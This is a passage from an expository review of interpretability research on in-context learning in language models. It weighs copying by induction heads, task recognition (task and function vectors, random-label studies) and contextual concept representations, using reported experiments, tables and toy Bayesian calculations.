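Some evidence suggests that copying becomes more selective as models grow. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), which examined how models copy a number from their written reasoning into their final answer, reports that two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied less indiscriminately than smaller ones. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model in Liu's tests, Qwen3-8B, showed the largest effect. In the invented-word test by Yang and colleagues, about a third of 17 models preferred the copied answer.

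There is less evidence about the most capable models. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of seven models' reasoning, including a Claude model's, that consisted of three-token sequences also found in the prompt. The share ranged from 20.0% to 43.7% for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and rose with longer prompts. But a model solving a word problem has to restate some of the problem's facts, so this overlap does not show that the model would repeat a false label.

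### Copying alone cannot explain why replication fades

The copying view explains the results beyond N=1 less well. As Xu and colleagues added correct demonstrations of other concepts, LLaMA3-70B gradually stopped writing "K", although the matching line was still in the prompt.

Matching and copying could well explain why "K" became less likely. Each new line puts another word after an arrow, so a head that matches mainly on the arrow also attends to "crepe", "moon" and many others, and K gets a smaller share of its attention. But the lost probability should then go to words like "crepe" and "moon", whereas the model increasingly wrote "dog", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

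Another possible reply is that something blocks the copying. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites earlier work that found attention heads that suppress copying. If such heads suppressed "K", the model could answer from stored knowledge instead, much as accuracy rose when Ali and colleagues removed the copying neurons. Proponents of the view would still have to explain why lines about pancakes and moons would trigger the suppression.

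Both replies also require some process other than copying to produce "dog", and Şahin and colleagues showed that such a process can develop without much copying. They trained two billion-parameter models, one normally and one with no training signal from the tokens that copying could predict. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. They then gave both models five demonstrations of tasks such as matching countries to capitals. The normal model scored 20.6% on average, but only 15.1% when none of the demonstrations had the same answer as the query, so about a quarter of its score depended on having the answer in the prompt. In that condition, the second model scored 22.1%.

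## The view that examples only show which task is meant

On the task-recognition view, the word "dog" comes from stored knowledge, and the demonstrations only show the model what to do with the description. The text after an arrow could be a name, a translation, a category such as "animal" or a code letter. Lines about pancakes and moons indicate that it should be a name, even though they have nothing to do with dogs. The view therefore explains how such lines could change LLaMA3-70B's answer from "K" to a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, which copying could not explain.

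### Recognising a task as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the view a mathematical form. It starts from the fact that a training document usually keeps to one subject and style. A model that has identified the text as a short biography can predict that a nationality will follow the name, and an occupation will follow the nationality. The paper calls this hidden property of a document its "concept", meaning something like a task or a type of text, not an object such as a dog.

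A prompt with demonstrations calls for the same kind of inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". With "task" in place of "concept", their formula for the model's prediction is:

```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | task, prompt) p(task | prompt) d(task)
```

For each possible task, we multiply the probability of the output given that task by the probability of the task given the prompt. The integral adds up these products. As examples accumulate, p(task | prompt) concentrates on one task and the others stop affecting the answer.

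Prompts are not much like training documents, though. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely comes straight after "German". Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right task, given enough examples, if the information each example gives about the task outweighs the confusion from these unnatural joins. The weight of every wrong task then shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The proof assumes that a simple statistical process generates all text and that the model has learned this process perfectly.

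They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five tasks. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the prompts used tasks absent from the training text, as we would expect if demonstrations only help a model identify a task it already knows. But a model trained on much of the web might handle a new task by combining familiar ones, and a model trained on only five tasks has few to combine.

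### Do the labels have to be right?

If demonstrations only identify a task, a few wrong labels may do no harm, because the inputs and the range of labels can be enough to identify it. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They gave 16 demonstrations to models with up to 175 billion parameters, and drew each demonstration's label at random from the possible answers. For nearly all the models, accuracy was only 0 to 5 percentage points lower than with correct labels.

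Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. On their account, the model learned in training that a glowing review goes with "positive", so it doesn't need the prompt to establish the link.

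However, random labels are still right about half the time when there are two possible answers. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on the classification tasks, though it still did much better than without demonstrations. The copying effect Lyu and colleagues found is another exception.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

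- Correct labels, which allow the model to do both.
- Random labels, which leave it only the option of recognising the task.
- Arbitrary symbols used consistently, such as 0 for every positive review and 1 for every negative one. The model has to learn this code from the pairs, since each prompt assigns the symbols afresh.

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Accuracy with symbols rose with model size and the number of examples, and the largest models, given 32 examples, scored well above their random-label results. So large models can learn a new link between inputs and labels from the examples, as well as recognise a task and apply a link they already know. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training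 Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that these two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

A defender of the view could reply that "sort these reviews by sentiment, using whatever symbols the list uses" is a familiar task. Pan and colleagues concede that linking new patterns to old knowledge might count as an "advanced form" of task recognition. This reply preserves the view but weakens it, because almost any success could then count as recognising a sufficiently general task.

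### Storing a task in a single vector

The best evidence for the view comes from inside the models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a single hidden state can do most of the work of a list of demonstrations. Their method is a form of activation patching:

1. The model reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. The researchers save the hidden state at the last arrow, taken from a middle layer. This is the task vector.
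3. The model reads only "Corn →", and the researchers overwrite the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector.
4. The model continues from there, and if the vector has captured the task, it answers "Yellow".

Across 18 tasks, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the demonstrations in the prompt. Without demonstrations or a task vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector came from a prompt about plums, so the colour of corn must have come from the model's weights.

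Hendel and colleagues then inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. For example, they gave LLaMA models demonstrations of returning the last item of a list, but inserted a vector taken from prompts for returning the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time, even though it still had access to the demonstrations. All these tasks were simple and had one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues also did not explain how the model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, but says that how it encodes a task is poorly understood.

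Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms. Then they shuffled the labels in new prompts so the pairs no longer followed the rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to form a function vector.

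Adding this vector to GPT-J's hidden states raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%, averaged over six tasks. With no demonstrations, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence of the form "When I think of x, I usually", it produced the antonym of x 61.1% of the time with the vector and never without it.

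The shuffled prompts also show that correct pairs can matter a great deal. Todd and colleagues used only queries that GPT-J answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so its accuracy started at 100%. Shuffling the labels reduced it to 39.1%, a far larger drop than the few points Min and colleagues found for classification.

### Task heads or copying heads?

Induction heads, which copy, and function-vector heads could both contribute to in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

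Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both measures, but a typical function-vector head behaves more like an induction head than 90% to 95% of all heads do. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing the top function-vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it greatly.

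This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who credited induction heads with most in-context learning. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares predictions early and late in a text, they also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but their smallest models. Many function-vector heads were induction heads early in training and changed later, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

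The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by how much they help a model produce correct answers, but select induction heads by where they attend in a string of random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using different tasks to select the heads and to test them. Their prompts also didn't contain the answer to the query, so the model could not have copied it. In the proxy-label test, the prompt contains a label for the same description that the model can copy, so induction heads may matter much more.

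Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, give induction heads a larger role in recognising tasks. Working mainly on classification, they looked for heads that make the whole set of labels more likely and heads that favour the right label over the others. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the first group. An induction head that copies both "positive" and "negative" can help a model recognise what kind of answer to give without helping it choose between the two labels.

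### When every pair is wrong

The reverse dictionary gives a clearer test of whether pairings matter, because the model has to produce a word instead of choosing from a short list. The table gives the percentage of right words for five of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2024, with the query in ordinary English when there were no demonstrations:

| Model | 24 correct pairs | No demonstrations | 24 wrong pairs |
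|---|---|---|---|
| llama2-13b | 78.3% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| mistral-7b | 77.6% | 58.0% | 1.8% |
| falcon-7b | 72.5% | 39.5% | 1.7% |
| falcon-rw-7b | 67.8% | 45.6% | 54.5% |
| pythia-6b9 | 60.1% | 30.6% | 47.0% |

Llama2-13b could name more than half the objects with no examples but almost none after 24 wrong pairs, even though its stored knowledge had not changed. Ten of the 15 models scored below 7% in this condition. The prompt still contained descriptions of objects, ordinary words and the same arrows, which is most of what Min and colleagues considered important. Only the match between descriptions and words was missing, so it is wrong to say that pairings hardly matter for this model.

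The result still supports a version of the task-recognition view in which models infer the task from how descriptions and words are paired. If "crepe" follows the description of the moon and "moon" follows the description of a hedgehog, the task is evidently not to name the thing described. A model that has inferred this has no basis for answering "dog", even if it has learned the word well.

Min and colleagues suggested that examples might not need correct answers in open-ended tasks either, but they did not test this. In their classification tasks, a model that can only choose between "positive" and "negative" will often be right even if the examples have confused it about the task. In the reverse dictionary, however, a model that stops naming things can write any of thousands of words and will almost never produce the right one by chance. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the probability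 of the right word has fallen only enough for another word to become more likely.

Pythia-6b9 behaved more like the models in the classification experiments. It did better with 24 wrong pairs than with no examples, so it probably took the format from the list and largely ignored the mismatches. Size does not explain the difference, since the smaller pythia-2b8 fell to 5.5%. Training may be part of the reason, because falcon-rw-7b, which kept 54.5%, was trained on far less data than falcon-7b, which kept 1.7%. Xu and colleagues left the question for later work. The wrong pairs also altered the models' internal representations of the objects, which is more relevant to the contextual-inference view.

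### A toy calculation for the false label

A model that infers the task from pairings can also produce both results of the proxy-label test, copying the label at N=1 and giving the right word later. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model considers only two tasks. In one, labels are arbitrary codes, and a repeated description gets the same code. In the other, labels name the thing described. Names are much more common in training text, so the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for codes and 0.9 for names.

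The first line pairs the wolf description with K. This label is unlikely under either task, but much less so if labels are codes. Say that its probability is 0.001 for codes and 0.000001 for names. The second line pairs the pancake description with "crepe", which has a probability of 0.0001 as a code and 0.8 as a name. To update the odds, we multiply them by the ratio of these probabilities each time:

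```
odds of codes to names at the start:  0.1 / 0.9                   = 0.111
after "K":                            0.111 × (0.001 / 0.000001)  = 111
after "crepe":                        111 × (0.0001 / 0.8)        = 0.0139
```

After "K", codes are about 111 times as likely as names, so the model writes "K". After "crepe", names are about 72 times as likely as codes, so the model writes "dog" if it has learned the word. The matching line is still in the prompt, but the model treats it as an error. The calculation needs only a pair that the model can recognise as correct, regardless of how pancakes relate to dogs.

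The same arithmetic suggests why the smaller LLaMA3-8B stopped answering "accordion" sooner than "K". A letter is better evidence of a code than a word is, because a list of codes is quite likely to use a single letter but much less likely to use the particular word "accordion". If "accordion" were only ten times as likely under codes as under names, instead of a thousand times, the odds after the first line would be about even, and it would take less evidence to reverse them.

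But the toy model leaves out a third possibility: the list gives ordinary names for everything except the wolf description, whose label is K. This fits every line of the prompt, and no number of correct lines about other objects counts against it. A language model that gave this possibility much weight would still write "K" at N=24. To explain the switch to "dog", a defender of the view needs the extra assumption that models assign such exceptions a very low probability from the start. This is plausible, since few documents contain lists of this kind.

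The view also has trouble explaining the results when the repeated label is correct. Suppose LLaMA3-70B cannot name some object correctly without help. With one example, it may treat the label as a code and copy it, which gives the right answer. When further lines establish that the task is naming, it may use what it learned in training instead and get the word wrong. This could explain why accuracy declined towards the standard level as the prompt grew, but not why it eventually fell below that level.

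### Why the real shift is gradual

In the toy example, a single correct line reverses the answer, whereas LLaMA3-70B shifted gradually as the number of examples grew. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a personality, such as a psychopath's or a moral nihilist's, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. As examples were added, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

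They modelled the curve by supposing that the model weighs two possibilities, that it should adopt the personality or that it should not. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's hidden states, their equation is:

```
log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)
```

Here b reflects how likely the personality seems before any examples, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. If α were 0, each example would add the same amount to the log odds, as in ordinary Bayesian updating with equally informative examples. With α between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. When α is 0.5, four examples count for twice as much as one. When fitted to part of the data, the equation predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98.

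Diminishing returns alone would not repair the toy model, because its first correct line is already strong enough to reverse the odds. That line must also count for much less. Suppose the log odds in favour of codes start at 4.71, the natural logarithm of 111, and that n correct lines reduce them by 1.5 × √n instead of by about 9 each. The probability that labels are codes then falls slowly:

| Correct lines added | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
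|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of codes | 99% | 96% | 85% | 49% | 22% | 7% |

These numbers are also invented. The original toy model derived the strength of the evidence from how likely each label was, while this one sets it to a value chosen to produce a gradual curve. Bigelow and colleagues similarly estimated their values from the language model's behaviour. Their equation describes how quickly evidence accumulates, but not why a correct example should count for so little.

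The strength of the evidence also varies between models and tasks. Llama-3.1-70B began to match a personality after a few examples. The 8-billion-parameter model often needed more, and it needed many more still to learn flipped sentiment labels. But the examples in each personality or sentiment prompt all agreed with one another. A proxy-label prompt contains one line that conflicts with the rest, and the query repeats that line, so its evidence may not weaken in the same way.

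A gradual curve may not require weak evidence, because the proxy-label curves are averages and could hide abrupt switches in individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their equation to averages over many prompts, and they note that it describes these better than the raw data. The toy model could explain why the switches would come at different points. A description that the model cannot name provides little evidence that the task is naming, so one prompt might need several correct lines where another needs only one.

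## The view that models build concepts from context

A model that has recognised the task can answer "dog" without relating dogs to anything else in the prompt. On the contextual-inference view, the other concepts matter too. Xu and colleagues propose that a model first turns the description into an internal representation of the concept, in a way that depends on the rest of the prompt, and then finds a word for it:

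```
h = encode(description | context)
word = predict(h)
```

On this account, LLaMA3-70B stopped answering "K" because the correct lines about other objects changed h, the hidden state at the final arrow.

People do something similar in conversation, as Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Suppose a friend back from a hike mentions sharp spikes that disappeared into the woods. We would think of a hedgehog or a porcupine but not a sea urchin, because sea urchins don't live in woods. Neighbouring lines in a prompt could help a model in the same way. "A wooden object for hitting a ball" might be a bat or a mallet, but lines about wickets and umpires would make a bat more likely.

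### Meaning as a matter of relations

The view draws on conceptual role semantics, a philosophical theory on which a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, rather than in a link to things in the world. Having the concept of a dog would then mean, among other things, being ready to infer that a dog is an animal and that it may bark. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block both wrote about the theory. It appeals to people who study language models because a model trained only on text, with no contact with dogs, might still have learned the relations that make up the concept of a dog. If meaning required such contact, the model could not have the concept.

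However, the theory concerns a concept's place among everything a thinker knows. A person's concept of a dog has that place regardless of what someone has just mentioned. A model could therefore have concepts in this sense, all of them learned in training, and still use demonstrations only to recognise the task. Evidence for the contextual-inference view has to show that the prompt affects how models represent a concept, and that their answers depend on this effect.

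### Comparing relations across prompts

Xu and colleagues looked for such effects with representational similarity analysis, which compares two sets of representations by checking whether the same concepts are close together in both. They ran the reverse dictionary task with different numbers of demonstrations and, for each query, saved LLaMA3-70B's hidden state at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer. For each number of demonstrations, they calculated how similar the states were for every pair of concepts.

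With only three concepts, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Similarity with 1 demonstration | Similarity with 120 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| dog and fox | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| fox and accordion | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dog and accordion | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The method ignores the sizes of these numbers and compares only their order. Dogs and foxes are the most similar pair in both columns, but the other two pairs swap places. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 in one column and 1, 3, 2 in the other, and the alignment is the correlation between them:

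```
1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5
```

Identical orders would give 1 and opposite orders would give −1. The full dataset has over a million pairs, but the calculation is the same. The hidden states can change a lot without lowering the alignment, as long as the concepts keep their relative positions.

Xu and colleagues took the states formed after 120 demonstrations as their reference. Alignment with this reference was already 0.800 after one demonstration, rose to 0.970 after 24, and barely changed afterwards. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern, and its correlation with alignment across numbers of demonstrations was 0.976.

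That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any measure that rises quickly up to 24 demonstrations and then levels off would correlate strongly with accuracy. It was also calculated from few points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.730 to 1.000.

The starting value of 0.800 is more informative, because one line about an unrelated object can't teach a model how more than a thousand other objects relate to one another. Most of this structure must therefore come from training. The relations also hold between queries that the model handled in separate prompts, so a high alignment shows that the states for dogs and foxes are close together whichever demonstrations precede them, not that the model related the dog to the pancake.

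Xu and colleagues describe the structure as "context-independent" and take this as a sign of abstraction. That seems reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that neighbouring concepts shape the representation. Each run used a different random selection of demonstrations. If the particular objects mattered much, different selections should produce different relations, but the relations became more alike as demonstrations were added. We would expect this if the examples mainly helped the model recall relations it had already learned.

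The comparison with people also tests what the model learned in training. Similarities between LLaMA3-70B's states correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of the similarity of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's states predicted 52.41% of their choices, well above the 33% expected from guessing but below the ceiling of about 67.67% set by disagreements among people.

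Context can still move a concept without rearranging the whole structure. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* (2026) studied this in six families of models, with 500 million to 30 billion parameters. How far a concept moved depended partly on how concrete it was. The movements in one model also predicted those in other models better than chance, so even the way context changes a concept seems to be partly learned in training.

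### What poor examples do to the representations

The controls in the 2024 paper give stronger evidence that the prompt matters. Xu and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the final arrow placed each object near others of its kind. They sorted 1,112 objects into 18 categories, such as animals, tools and furniture. For each object, they averaged the states of the other members of each category and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average.

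One control replaced the descriptions with the words themselves, so the model only had to repeat the last word:

```
crepe ⇒ crepe
moon ⇒ moon
dog ⇒
```

The right answer is "dog", just as in the reverse dictionary task. If the state at the arrow represented only the word about to appear, the two prompts should give similar results. The wrong pairs and the plain-English query from the accuracy tests served as further controls. The table shows the percentage of objects assigned to the right category for seven of the 15 models:

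| Model | 24 correct pairs | Repeating words | 24 wrong pairs | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama2-13b | 90.4% | 87.1% | 57.6% | 86.2% |
| mistral-7b | 91.5% | 86.7% | 45.0% | 87.4% |
| falcon-7b | 90.6% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 79.6% |
| llama2-7b | 89.0% | 44.0% | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| llama-13b | 89.5% | 38.0% | 57.6% | 54.3% |
| pythia-6b9 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| falcon-rw-7b | 90.4% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 87.7% |

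Correct pairs gave about 90% in every model, but the controls varied widely. Repeating words lowered the score by only 3.3 points in llama2-13b, but by more than 50 in llama-13b. Nearly all of the category structure in llama2-13b is therefore available without any description to interpret. Information about an object's features may remain even where the categories break down. When Xu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover particular features from the states, such as whether the object lives under water, word repetition did nearly as well as descriptions. The prompt seems to have changed how the model organized information about an object more than how much of that information was present.

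The effect of context is clearest with the wrong pairs. Llama2-13b's category accuracy fell from 90.4% to 57.6% even though the query description stayed the same, so the other lines changed how the model represented the object at the arrow, or at least what it represented there. Pythia-6b9 and falcon-rw-7b still named many objects correctly after wrong pairs, and they also kept their category structure.

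But the state at the arrow has to help predict the next word as well as represent the object. If wrong pairs lead a model to infer that the task is not naming, that state may carry less information about the object. The drop could therefore reflect a change in the inferred task, with no change in the model's knowledge of dogs or its processing of the description. Testing this would require examining states earlier in the query, such as the one at "wolf".

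### Finding a structure that the model uses

Well-organised hidden states could also be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2026, mainly with Llama-3.1 70B, by looking for a part of the hidden state that holds the relations among concepts and then interfering with it.

A hidden state in this model is a list of 8,192 numbers, which we can think of as a position in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A subspace is a smaller set of directions within that space, as the floor is a two-dimensional subspace of a room. One can split any position into the part along the floor and the height above it, and change one without touching the other. To find a subspace that mattered for concepts, Xu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

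1. They recorded the state at the final arrow in every layer, for all the query concepts.
2. In each layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the states varied most, keeping enough to cover 95% of the variation. These directions changed quickly up to about layers 36 to 40 and remained similar afterwards.
3. They applied generalised canonical correlation analysis to layers 38 to 79. This method looks for directions in each layer along which the same concepts line up in the same way.
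4. They shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times, which destroys any real agreement, and kept only the directions that agreed more than those in 95% of the shuffles.

About 1,180 dimensions remained, which Xu and colleagues call the conceptual subspace. As in the 2025 paper, the relations within it became more alike across prompts as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 24.

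### Restoring, removing and transferring the subspace

To test whether the model used the subspace, they first spoiled the prompt. They replaced the descriptions in the demonstrations, the words in the demonstrations, or the query with mismatched material of the same length. They then patched in the subspace part of the hidden state from a run with the intact prompt, leaving the rest of the state as it was. The measure was how much of the lost log probability of the right word this restored:

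```
share restored = (patched − spoiled) / (intact − spoiled)
```

For example, suppose the log probability of "dog" is −0.1 with the intact prompt, −5.1 with the spoiled one and −0.6 after patching. The patch has restored 4.5 of the 5 points lost, or 90%. But the probability of "dog" fell from 90% to 0.6% and recovered only to 55%, so the model can still give a fair number of wrong answers when the share restored is high.

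With 24 demonstrations, the best layers gave these results:

| What was spoiled | Share restored | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | 90.92% | about 40 |
| Words in the demonstrations | 87.81% | about 40 |
| The query | 98.15% | about 42 |

A random subspace of the same size restored far less, so the original subspace carries information that affects the answer. The similarity analysis could not show this.

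The content of that information is less certain. Hendel and colleagues' task vector came from a prompt with a different query, so it could carry the task but not the answer. When Xu and colleagues spoiled the demonstrations, they patched in a state from an intact prompt with the same query. By layer 40 that state may already point towards "dog", and patching it in would then restore the answer however the model had reached it. The result fits equally well with a model that has related the dog to other concepts and one that has recognised the naming task and looked up the word in stored knowledge.

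The evidence from attention heads is ambiguous in the same way. The heads that mattered most when the demonstrations were spoiled were in layers 17 to 40, and before about layer 38 they attended mainly to the demonstrations. Later heads attended more to the query. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model first builds the subspace from the demonstrations and then uses it to interpret the query. But a model that only checks whether the words name the things described would also have to read the demonstrations first.

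Removing the subspace made the right word less likely but did not destroy performance. At the worst layers, the log probability fell by a little more than 1, which cuts a probability of 90% to about 33%. Keeping only the subspace left performance almost intact until the last layers. So the subspace is nearly sufficient for the answer, but the model can also reach the answer without it.

Removing the subspace did less damage when the model had more demonstrations. Xu and colleagues see this, together with the results of keeping only the subspace, as a sign of "more robust reliance" on it. I think the smaller damage suggests the opposite, since a model seems to depend less on the subspace if removing it does less damage.

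Xu and colleagues tested whether the difference between two concepts' states means the same thing in two prompts with different demonstrations. They used a separate set of concepts to learn how the first prompt's subspace maps onto the second's. With this mapping, they translated the difference between the dog and hedgehog states in the first prompt and added it to the hedgehog's state in the second. If the difference means the same thing in both prompts, the answer should shift from "hedgehog" towards "dog".

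At layer 44, a patch from a prompt with different demonstrations raised the log odds of the new answer over the old one by about 17, which multiplies the odds by more than 20 million. A patch from the same prompt had only a slightly larger effect. The model's answers therefore depend on differences between concepts that keep their meaning when the demonstrations change, which is good evidence against the view that the model stores concepts as a table of separate, unrelated entries. However, the relation between the concepts probably comes from training, since it carries over to a prompt with different examples.

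Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The damage from removing the subspace shows that the model has overlapping routes to the same answer. Their methods find only linear structure and favour high-variance directions that persist across layers, so they could miss information that a single layer uses briefly. A larger subspace of 2,048 dimensions restored more of the answer but was less consistent between prompts, which suggests that some useful information depends on the context.

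The effects were also weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual one or better. The 70B model showed the same pattern on antonyms, capital cities, landmarks and national parks, so the pattern was not specific to concepts inferred from descriptions. This makes the finding more general, but it also makes it more likely that the model assembles many kinds of answers in that subspace.

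### Relations that exist only in the prompt

In the reverse dictionary task, the model has already learned in training how dogs relate to foxes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, used relations that no model could have learned in training. They placed familiar words such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. Without mentioning the grid, they gave the model a long random walk across it, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, and the model had to continue the walk.

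For each word, the researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's recent hidden states, then plotted the averages in two dimensions, using the directions along which they differed most. After enough steps of the walk, the plot looked like the grid, with words that were neighbours in the walk close together. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring that the prompt described.

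Park and colleagues also appeal to conceptual role semantics, and their experiment suits the theory better than the reverse dictionary does. The prompt gives "apple" a new role, and the representation of "apple" changes to fit, so this structure comes from the prompt.

Training still influenced the model's representations. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in those representations continued to show the ordinary week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to follow the scrambled order in its answers. *Context Is King* (2026) reports a similar result from causal tests of prompts that contradict relations learned in training. In those tests, the relations in the prompt determined the model's answers.

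### A by-product of copying?

Copying could be a simpler explanation for the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" is a valid next step whenever "apple" comes up again, and an induction head can supply it. To test this, Park and colleagues worked out how accuracy would grow if a model needed to see a word once, or twice, before it could recall a valid step. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. This matched neither curve, but the mismatch rules out only these two idealised kinds of copying.

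*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) tested copying directly, by switching off attention heads in the same model. Normally, the model gave valid next words a total probability of about 90% after a thousand tokens. Here is what remained without various heads:

| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid next word |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
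| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

Previous-token heads are the first half of the pair that does the copying, and induction heads are the second. Removing the previous-token heads made the grid disappear from the plot, whereas removing the induction heads left the grid in place but made the model's predictions much worse. So a neat grid inside the model is not enough for good predictions.

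Previous-token heads can also explain where the grid comes from. They mix some of the previous word into the current one, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. After many steps, the average state for "apple" contains a little of each of its neighbours. This mixing is enough to produce a recognisable grid from 16 random lists of numbers, after a single round of adding to each list the average of its neighbours' lists. But mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, since previous-token heads work from the start.

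But copying cannot produce a step that never appeared in the walk. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) left some connections out of the walk and then tested them. The model still favoured these unseen neighbours over non-neighbours, so it had inferred something about the layout. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) mixed evidence for a grid with evidence for a ring. The more evidence there was for the ring, the longer the model took to settle on the grid. If attention heads only counted which word followed which, evidence for one layout would not delay the other in this way. Much of the performance in Park and colleagues' task probably comes from copying, and some from inference about the layout.

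### Whether models can use what they have built

Even a real representation of the grid would be of little value if the model could only use it to continue the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use it for another task. After the walk, they gave the model examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and asked it to apply the rule to a new case. The two words in such a pair are never next to each other in the walk, so the model has to use the grid's layout.

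Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did poorly, scoring at most about 40% on the four-by-four grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Newer models may well do better.

Another of their experiments shows that models can have such a representation but use it only in narrow circumstances. The open models continued the walk reliably when it was part of their own reply, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. Their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call representations like these largely "inert", meaning present but not helpful for producing the answer.

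Demonstrations can help models use the representations they build from context. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, began the prompt with up to 32 complete examples, each with its own walk, rule and answers. Every example arranged the words differently, so the model could not copy an answer from one to another. Nine models from seven families improved, and examples from grids of a different shape also helped.

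Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden states which words were neighbours. It did equally well with and without the examples, so the examples did not improve the representation of the layout. They did change where in the hidden state the layout was. With more examples, the layout moved into different directions, and erasing those directions damaged the answers more, relative to erasing random ones. The models built the layout from the final walk with or without the examples from other layouts, but those examples helped them use it.

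Something similar might happen in the reverse dictionary task. The correct lines about pancakes and moons may barely change the model's representation of a dog, but make the model more likely to answer from that representation than to copy the answer from the matching line. The model would then have the kind of structured concepts that Xu and colleagues describe, but the demonstrations would mainly show it how to use them, as the task-recognition view holds.

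## The view that models look up labels by meaning

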